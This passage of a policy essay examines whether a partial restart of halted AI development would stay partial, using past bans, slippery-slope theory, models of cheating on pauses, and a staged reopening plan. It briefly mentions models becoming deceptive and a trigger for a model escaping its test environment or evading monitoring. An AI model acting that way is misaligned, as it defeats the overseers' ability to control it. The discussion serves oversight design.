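The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. They were exempted mainly because a ban on them would have been hard to verify. Instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

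The exemption also helped win support for the treaty. American military leaders wanted a large underground testing programme in return for backing it, and President Kennedy promised them one before the Senate voted. The two superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, by the Arms Control Association's count.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total up to the end of 1963 | 347 | 221 | 568 |
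| 1962, the busiest year | 96 | 79 | 175 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 | 73 |
| 1978 | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| 1984 | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Total from 1964 to the last test | 683 | 494 | 1,177 |

The exemption kept the arms race going without speeding it up much. Whether testing grew depends on the comparison. The number of tests doubled, and the yearly average rose from 30 before 1964 to about 41 over the next 29 years, but neither country came close to its 1962 total again. American testing declined from the late 1960s, while Soviet testing rose until the end of the 1970s.

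The treaty largely achieved its most popular aim, to end radioactive fallout. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. France and China, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Moving tests underground also made them smaller. All countries' atmospheric tests released energy equal to about 440 million tonnes of TNT in total, while underground tests, though much more numerous, released about 90 million.

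However, the treaty did little to stop the superpowers from designing new weapons, since they could learn most of what they needed from underground tests. The parties promised in its preamble to hold further talks on ending all tests, but fallout had been the main cause of public anger, and much of the pressure for a complete ban faded once testing moved underground. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the limit did not formally take effect until 1990. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996, but it has never come into force.

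A training-first restart could have a similar result if the public felt safe from misuse and lost interest while companies kept developing stronger models.

### The one-off sale of ivory

In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, agreed to ban international commercial trade in ivory. They later made exceptions for stocks that African governments had collected, mostly from elephants that had died naturally. In 1999 Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sold about 50 tonnes to Japan. In 2008 those three countries and South Africa sold about 102 tonnes to China and Japan. The sellers had to spend the money on conservation, and they agreed not to propose another sale for nine years.

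Supporters hoped that legal ivory would satisfy some buyers and push down the price that poachers could get. Opponents feared that it would make ivory respectable again and let smugglers pass off illegal tusks as legal ones. Solomon Hsiang and Nitin Sekar tested this in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (2016). They used records from dozens of sites in Africa and Asia, where rangers note how each dead elephant they find was killed. The usual measure is

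proportion illegally killed = carcasses of poached elephants / all carcasses found.

Hsiang and Sekar found that poaching jumped by about 66% when CITES announced the ivory sale in 2008, and stayed higher. Estimated smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. They found no matching jump in natural deaths, or in other likely causes of poaching such as Chinese incomes and Chinese investment in Africa.

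The statisticians Fiona Underwood and Robert Burn objected that the study gave every site equal weight, however few carcasses rangers had found there. Suppose rangers find two carcasses at one site, both poached, and 100 at another, of which 20 were poached. The average of the two proportions is 60%, but only 22 of the 102 elephants, or about 22%, were poached. When Underwood and Burn allowed for the number of carcasses, they found no sudden jump in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar replied that their result still held after further checks.

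The critics have the stronger argument about timing. CITES's own monitoring programme shows poaching rising steadily from about 2006 to a peak in 2011, so the rise probably began before the sale. The sale could still have made an existing trend worse. The announcement reached every site at once, so researchers had no unaffected elephants to compare with, and a better statistical model can't fully solve that problem.

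The ivory exemption grew once, when the second "one-off" sale was twice the size of the first. It stopped growing after that, as CITES members rejected proposals for new sales in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and China closed its domestic ivory market at the end of 2017. If the sale did harm, it did so by helping people break the ban, which a count of legal sales would not show. A permitted AI service could do similar harm if developers used its output to train forbidden models.

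### Which exemptions shrank?

| Exemption | Who granted it | Did it expire? | Was the total capped? | Did substitutes exist? | How did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's whaling permits | Japan | Yes, but Japan renewed it | No | Yes, for much of the research | Japan left the treaty in 2019 |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The treaty's members, with expert advice | Every year | Yes | Yes, and more each year | No requests after 2025 |
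| Methyl bromide, quarantine and shipping | Each country | No | No | For many uses | It continues |
| Neonicotinoids in the EU | Each member state | After 120 days, but renewable | No | Disputed | The 2023 ruling ended it for seeds under an express ban |
| Neonicotinoids in England | The UK government | Every year, but renewable | No, though limited to one crop and bad years | Disputed | The government refused in 2025 |
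| Underground nuclear tests | The treaty itself | No | Size from 1974, but never number | Not at first; computer simulation later | The superpowers stopped by 1992 |
| Ivory sales | The treaty's members | Yes | Yes | Partly, such as mammoth ivory | No sale since 2008 |

Expiry dates alone did little to shrink exemptions. Japan's permits and the emergency pesticide authorisations all expired, and governments issued new ones. The methyl bromide exemptions shrank because people who did not benefit from them decided each renewal, started from a lower figure each time and required new evidence that nothing else would work. Where users or their own governments decided, the exemption usually lasted until a court, an election or a fall in demand ended it.

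Three of the cases show that exemptions do not always grow. Critical uses of methyl bromide started very high but fell almost to zero. CITES members allowed two ivory sales and then refused more, and the British government ended its pesticide permits after four years. Even where exemptions grew or persisted, the bans were still useful, since far fewer whales died and nuclear fallout almost disappeared.

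Substitutes may matter more than any rule. Governments could be strict about methyl bromide because their farmers had other ways to grow strawberries, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of good rules from that of good alternatives. A government that exempted medical AI from a halt could copy the methyl bromide rules by setting a yearly total of computation and making developers show each time that a smaller or narrower model would not work, but it could not assume that substitutes would appear.

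Exemptions for AI would also have to shrink faster than those for methyl bromide. A tonne of methyl bromide did the same damage in 2014 as in 2005, whereas the same amount of computation achieves more each year. If it achieves three times as much each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, cutting the permitted computation by a third annually would still let the effective total double every year.

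Five cases cannot show how often exemptions grow. These five are famous partly because people fought over their exemptions, and a ban whose exemptions stayed small and uncontroversial would be less likely to attract lawsuits, campaigns or studies. The answer also depends on how one counts. Methyl bromide had one exemption that vanished and one that survived, and the nuclear test ban looks like growth if one counts explosions but not if one compares each later year with 1962. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list every ban of a certain kind before looking at what happened to the exemptions.

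## Does a partial restart tend to become a full one?

Past bans are too few to show whether a partial restart of AI development would stay partial. Theory can't provide the odds either, but it can identify what would loosen the limits and what might keep them in place. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which one decision, which a person may like, makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision the person opposes. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another analysis of slippery slope arguments, points out that the later decision need not be inevitable or even probable. Volokh adds that a clear distinction between the two decisions offers little protection, because the people who make the later one may prefer to draw the line somewhere else.

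A partial restart that becomes a full one has not necessarily failed. If good evidence shows that the stopped work is safe, people should allow it, as American officials mostly did with recombinant DNA. The danger is that people will drop the limits without that evidence.

### How limits give way

A limit can rise a long way through increases that each seem too small to fight. If a government raised a cap on training by 10% a month, the cap would be almost ten times as high after two years (1.1^24 ≈ 9.8). Volokh argues that small changes get through because most people are too busy to study them, so a small group that cares intensely can win, and because anyone who objects risks looking petty or extreme. Each increase also changes what people regard as normal, since many assume that if the law allows something, it is probably all right. A year of legal training runs at one size can then be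 used to argue for allowing the next size, even if nobody has checked whether the first was safe.

Permitted work can also make the next step cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city is voting on whether to put cameras on street lamps. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of each group that wants cameras would vote against them because of the cost. Cameras with face recognition therefore get only 42% of the vote, while plain cameras get 56% (14% + 42%). Once the plain cameras are up, their cost no longer matters, and 60% vote to add face recognition. The people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most disliked, although nobody's opinion of surveillance has changed.

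Permitted AI work would make a full restart cheaper in a similar way. A company allowed to train medical models keeps its engineers employed and its data centre and training software working, so a later government can allow general models without these having to be rebuilt. Government inspectors also gain experience, and once they have supervised 50 small training runs without trouble, more voters will trust them with a large one. The inspectors may deserve that trust, but small runs don't prepare them well for problems that only stronger models cause.

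Customers, employees and investors gain a stake in whatever work resumes. Volokh imagines a law that legalises marijuana but bans advertising it. The industry would gain money, staff and friendly legislators, and would probably use them against the advertising ban. A law can also shift a vote by changing the size of a group. Suppose half the public owns guns, and 80% of owners and 25% of everyone else oppose a handgun ban. The ban fails, with 52.5% against it. If a law that makes guns harder to buy reduces owners to 40% of the public, opposition falls to 47% and the ban passes. A partial restart of AI would enlarge the group that favours further development, since a hospital that comes to depend on a permitted model will want its successor.

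The same stake can protect the limits, though, because a licensed company would lose its advantage over excluded competitors if everyone could restart.

Blurred categories can also create pressure to widen a partial restart, because some people prefer a consistent rule to a compromise. Volokh gives the example of a state that pays for children to attend private schools, but not religious ones. Some voters who would have preferred no payments then support including religious schools, because excluding them seems unfair. In AI, if a regulator lets one company train a protein model, a company with a chemistry model of the same size will ask why it has to wait. If the answer depends on a difficult judgement about risk, the regulator may find it easier to allow both.

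Using AI companies' own categories would not help much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that outsiders often cannot compare or audit the thresholds at which these companies tighten their safeguards. A company can therefore justify the pace it wants while claiming to keep much the same commitments as its competitors.

Confusion about the rules could also push a country back towards a full halt. In another of Volokh's examples, some voters oppose a ban on marijuana but dislike an ignored law even more, so once a weak ban exists they vote to enforce it strictly. If companies openly evaded the terms of a partial restart, some of its supporters might decide that a full halt was the only enforceable rule.

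Fear of rivals would create pressure to loosen the limits even if voters and investors were content. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a game in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers in a game are only a rough guide to companies or governments, but the result fits what AI companies say about each other. A full halt roughly preserves developers' relative positions, but a partial restart lets some gain on others, which gives those who fall behind a reason to demand looser limits.

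Fear of disaster can offset a firm's fear of losing the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader eventually stops and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up, even without a government order. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Waiting is harder to sustain when firms can hide new abilities for longer, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

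If a partial restart goes well, the firms may conclude that the risk is low, and in this model low risk leads to racing. Their confidence may be reasonable if they have learned something about the stronger systems they want to build next, but if they have learned only that weak systems are safe, the success could encourage them to resume work on stronger ones recklessly.

### Why simple limits are easier to hold

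The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked why rivals often settle on simple limits, including ones that suit neither side especially well. Each side will stand firm at a position only if it expects the other not to push further, so both look for a position that stands out. Someone who has been demanding 60% of a sum can retreat to 50% and stop there, but if they drop to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep retreating. Similarly, a retreating army can make a stand at a river because no other stopping place is as obvious.

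One of Schelling's examples is poison gas, which Britain and Germany did not use against each other in the Second World War, under a largely unspoken agreement. Both sides could understand "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Similarly, the limit in the Korean War was no atomic weapons at all, because no cap on their size would have been as obvious.

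By this reasoning, "no training" is a much stronger limit than "no training above 10^24 FLOP", since there is no important difference between 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^24. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has this problem because it would let participating countries quadruple their production of robots and chips each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this growth limit would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and finds no obvious number that the countries would settle on.

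The argument is strongest where rivals cannot communicate well, as in wartime. Governments that write a treaty can define a number precisely, and Schelling notes that round numbers and precedents also attract agreement. A figure such as 10^24 could become a natural stopping place after some years in a treaty. Still, where possible, a government should prefer limits that differ in kind rather than degree, such as a ban on publishing weights, since a company cannot publish a model's weights gradually.

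### Why a partial restart might hold

A partial restart may leave fewer people willing to fight for a full one, because it returns some of the products and income that a full halt takes away. Volokh accepts that blocking a modest step can backfire if it makes people angry enough to demand a larger one.

How much a partial restart relieves the pressure for a full one depends on what people would still lack. Even AI frozen at today's abilities would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum post about Plan A. A bank that wants help with its paperwork would probably be satisfied with that, but a patient whose disease only a stronger model might help cure would not, nor would a general who expects stronger models to decide the next war.

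Permitted research can also show which limits are worth keeping. During a full halt, people would have to keep guessing which methods are dangerous. Planned Obsolescence describes the hope behind open, supervised research as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If a small experiment showed that one training method made models deceptive, a government could ban that method and ease its limits on others.

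Openness might also weaken the fear of rivals. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that if companies had to share their research, competitors could quickly copy any advance, so a company would earn less by pushing ahead. But a secret project could copy it too, so requiring companies to share is a better idea where inspectors already know where nearly all the chips are.

### When does cheating pay?

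The benefits of permitted work can also deter cheating, because a cheat might lose them. A simple model makes the trade-off clear. Let *g* be what an actor gains by breaking the limits, *p* the chance that someone catches it, and *L* what it loses if caught. It cheats when

*g* > *p* × *L*.

The table uses invented numbers.

| | Gain *g* | Chance of being caught *p* | Loss if caught *L* | *p* × *L* | What the actor does |
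|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 10 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | Complies |
| Partial restart | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 8 | Cheats |
| Partial restart with valuable permitted work | 10 | 0.4 | 30 | 12 | Complies |

The chance of detection falls by more than half after the partial restart, to 0.4, because forbidden work can hide among permitted work. At that chance of detection, the actor complies again if it stands to lose more than 25 in total. The total loss would reach 30 if the actor also stood to lose permitted work that it valued enough. Better monitoring would also restore compliance, since a loss of 20 is enough once the chance of detection rises above one half.

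In the model, the penalty follows automatically, but a government may hesitate to cut off an AI system that hospitals rely on. If the company thinks there is only a 60% chance that the government would impose the penalty, the expected loss falls from 12 to 7.2, and the company again gains by cheating. Making permitted work more valuable increases the threatened loss but can make the threat harder to believe. The government would do better if it could take away the company's profits while someone else kept the service running.

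False accusations also weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly punish an honest actor 10% of the time, the actor has an expected loss of 3 even without cheating. Cheating then adds only 9 to the expected loss instead of 12, so the actor would cheat for a gain of 10.

The gain from cheating may not stay at 10 either. Chips that a restart leaves running make cheating more attractive by shortening breakout time, but progress by lawful projects makes it less attractive because a secret project is then less likely to get ahead. An actor that expects lasting control over its rivals might put the gain at 1,000, and no realistic penalty would deter it.

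The model also leaves out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes it in a more detailed model of two countries that have agreed to pause. In the main example, which also uses invented values, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances without being caught in time gets 3.2, while the country that waited gets 0.6. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over complying. Getting caught in time lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0, because both countries then race. A country complies as long as the chance of being caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. That is encouragingly low, although a country that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would succeed about two times in three.

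Detecting cheating in time becomes harder as the pause goes on. At the start, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. Both countries keep adding chips, so the time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors have to work faster, and after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to the countries. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much as assumed, the agreement cannot work even at the start. A partial restart that lets companies keep buying chips for their customers would face the same problem, so its monitoring would have to improve even if its rules stayed the same.

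Gan's model covers only actors who break the rules. But a company does not need to break a limit if it can persuade a government to relax it, and most of the pressures Volokh describes are lawful in this way.

### Rules for resisting each pressure

If a law lists permitted work, any new method or project that fits no category stays banned until someone adds it to the list. A law that lists forbidden work instead lets companies do anything its drafters failed to think of. For example, a law written in 2023 to stop large pretraining runs would have allowed much of the later progress that came from reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues concede that new development methods could make even their own treaty less effective. A list of permitted work also delays useful ideas, so the regulator needs a quick procedure for adding them.

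**Expiry dates** guard against habit because they force someone to decide again. The date should end the permission to work and leave the halt in place. Finke warns that companies confident that a treaty will end will spend the remaining time preparing for that, and that they can organise their lobbying around the date. Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country that wanted a full restart might then try to get one by refusing every proposal. If a permission expires instead, disagreement leaves the work stopped. Expiry achieves little if the people who benefit can renew the permission themselves, as several past bans showed.

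A cap on the total computation used by exempt training runs would force the regulator to consider all the small steps together. With only a cap on each run, the regulator could approve fifty runs of 10^24 FLOP, which together would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as one large general-purpose model. If a new project could start only by taking computation from existing ones, each company would also have a reason to question the others' applications. The companies could still lobby together to raise the total, so legislators should make the total harder to change than the list of exemptions.

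The regulator should renew a company's permission each year only on fresh evidence, and should not count last year's permission as a reason to renew. The company should have to show, using tests that somebody else runs, that the work is still safe and that a smaller or narrower project would not do. The evidence should also cover the systems the company wants to build next. The regulator should not rely on any single measure. Finke points out that if a rule loosened whenever a year passed without an AI accident, someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident.

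A regulator should decide in advance which events will halt the work again, because companies in a race will argue that each event is a special case. OpenAI's second pause showed that a company may stop voluntarily after a small failure, but a government cannot rely on companies to do so.

Triggers are harder to use between countries. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its work and only 0.6 by waiting, so it will restart. A treaty that answered cheating with a complete halt would leave the honest country with the worse result. Automatic halts are therefore better suited to accidents and to domestic rules that a government can enforce on every company. To deal with cheating, a treaty would need penalties for the cheat and a simpler limit that both sides could fall back to. Schelling argues that rivals often respect a limit because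 they may not find another in time if they break it. Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This would give other members some warning before the country could use new capacity.

Another defence Volokh suggests is to give each side something in the same decision. A government could allow larger medical models while lowering the limit for general-purpose ones, so that neither side seemed to be winning. This might also make a restart easier to approve. People sometimes reject a change they like because they fear what will follow it, and Volokh argues that firm limits on the later steps can let them support the first.

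### Partial holds on drug trials

American regulators often stop research in part. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can later order a "clinical hold" if it finds a problem. Under FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2023), a procedure for biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies, a full hold stops every study under the application, while a partial hold stops only one study or part of one. Decentrialz's *What Happens When the FDA Places a Clinical Trial on Hold?* explains that the agency may stop new patients from joining while existing ones continue, or forbid high doses while allowing lower ones.

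In April 2018, the FDA stopped new patients from joining American trials of tazemetostat, a cancer drug, after a child taking it developed a second cancer. Patients whom the drug was already helping could stay on it. The agency lifted the hold that September and approved the drug in January 2020.

The procedure for restarting is strict but predictable:

1. The FDA tells the company at once that the work must stop, and within 30 days explains in writing what is wrong and how to fix it.
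2. The company sends its answer. If the answer leaves out something that the agency needs for a decision, the hold continues and the deadline for a decision does not start.
3. Once it has a complete answer, the agency has 30 days to lift the hold, change it or keep it.
4. The company may not resume until the agency tells it that it can.

A study that the FDA has put on hold stays stopped until the agency allows it to resume, whereas trials in a new programme may begin 30 days after the application unless the agency objects. An AI regulator could use both rules, letting minor work proceed unless it objects and requiring a written decision before anything it has already stopped can restart.

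Clinical holds can last more than a year. According to Camargo's *Navigating Clinical Holds*, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 applications in 2012 and 2013 and put 125 of them (9%) on hold. It released half within a year, and the other half waited longer or never restarted. The figures do not separate partial holds from full ones.

Drug companies also have unusually strong reasons to obey. They cannot sell a drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so breaking a hold would risk the whole product for a few months of extra data. A competitor's progress does not change this, because the competitor needs the same approval. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a forbidden model by using it internally, without needing permission to sell it.

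Two AI projects are harder to separate than two groups of patients in a drug trial. A harmful high dose does not affect the patients on the low dose, but two training runs may share code, a network and even starting weights. A partial hold on AI work would need to cut those links so that the team allowed to continue cannot reach the model that has to stay stopped.

### A sample sequence

A government that has halted all advanced AI work and wants to reopen it gradually could use the five steps below. Each step lasts at least six months, and each permission expires after a year unless the regulator renews it on new evidence. The figures are only illustrations.

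| Step | Limit | Check | Trigger for stopping again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing models return | Online services only, using models that have passed outside tests. No training, and no use in the companies' own AI research | A register of chips, inspectors on site, slow connections between chips, and interviews with staff | Signs of training at any site, or the theft or publication of weights |
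| 2. Narrow systems and repairs | Listed uses only, with up to 10^24 FLOP for each run and 10^25 a year in total. Repairs to existing models may use up to 10^23 | Inspectors read the code and data, and outsiders test each model before and after training | A model passes a fixed score on tests of biology, hacking or general ability |
| 3. Safety experiments on strong existing models | Offline sites only. Staff may test the models but not use them for other work, and companies must publish the safety results | Outside evaluators with access to staff, code and logs | A model escapes its test environment or evades the monitoring |
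| 4. One new general model at each licensed company | Twice the computation of the strongest model before the halt, reduced to allow for better algorithms | A safety case before the run, and outside tests at regular points during it | A failed test, or abilities well beyond the company's forecast |
| 5. Release of the new models | Vetted customers first, then the public. Weights stay private, and a model cannot help with AI research for its first 90 days | Independent tests and compulsory incident reports | Serious misuse that the safeguards should have prevented |

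Most triggers would stop only the step concerned, just as a partial clinical hold stops only part of a drug study. A failure in a safety experiment need not shut down a translation service. The theft of model weights or a hidden training run should stop everything until inspectors know how far the problem goes, because either would cast doubt on the checks for every other step.

The steps differ in kind, which should make them easier to defend than a number that rises every month. A company allowed to run and repair models must ask for new permission before training a bigger one. The boundary between steps 3 and 4 is probably the weakest, because safety experiments involve some RL and a company could gradually turn them into a training programme for a stronger model. The regulator would need to test step 3 models for general ability as well as safety, and cap the computation each experiment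 may use.

Step 4 lowers the compute limit about fivefold to allow for better algorithms. This assumes that the first three steps take six months each and that algorithms improve threefold a year, so the same computation achieves about 5.2 times as much by the time step 4 begins (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2). For a laboratory whose strongest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit would fall from 10^26 to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Without the reduction, the new model would be roughly as capable as one that needed 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP before the halt, which is slightly more than the hypothetical laboratory had planned for the large model it was halfway through training.

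No step in the sequence removes all the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting a treaty's restrictions might require years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. A government that lacked these could stay at step 3 for years while existing models remained in use and safety research continued.
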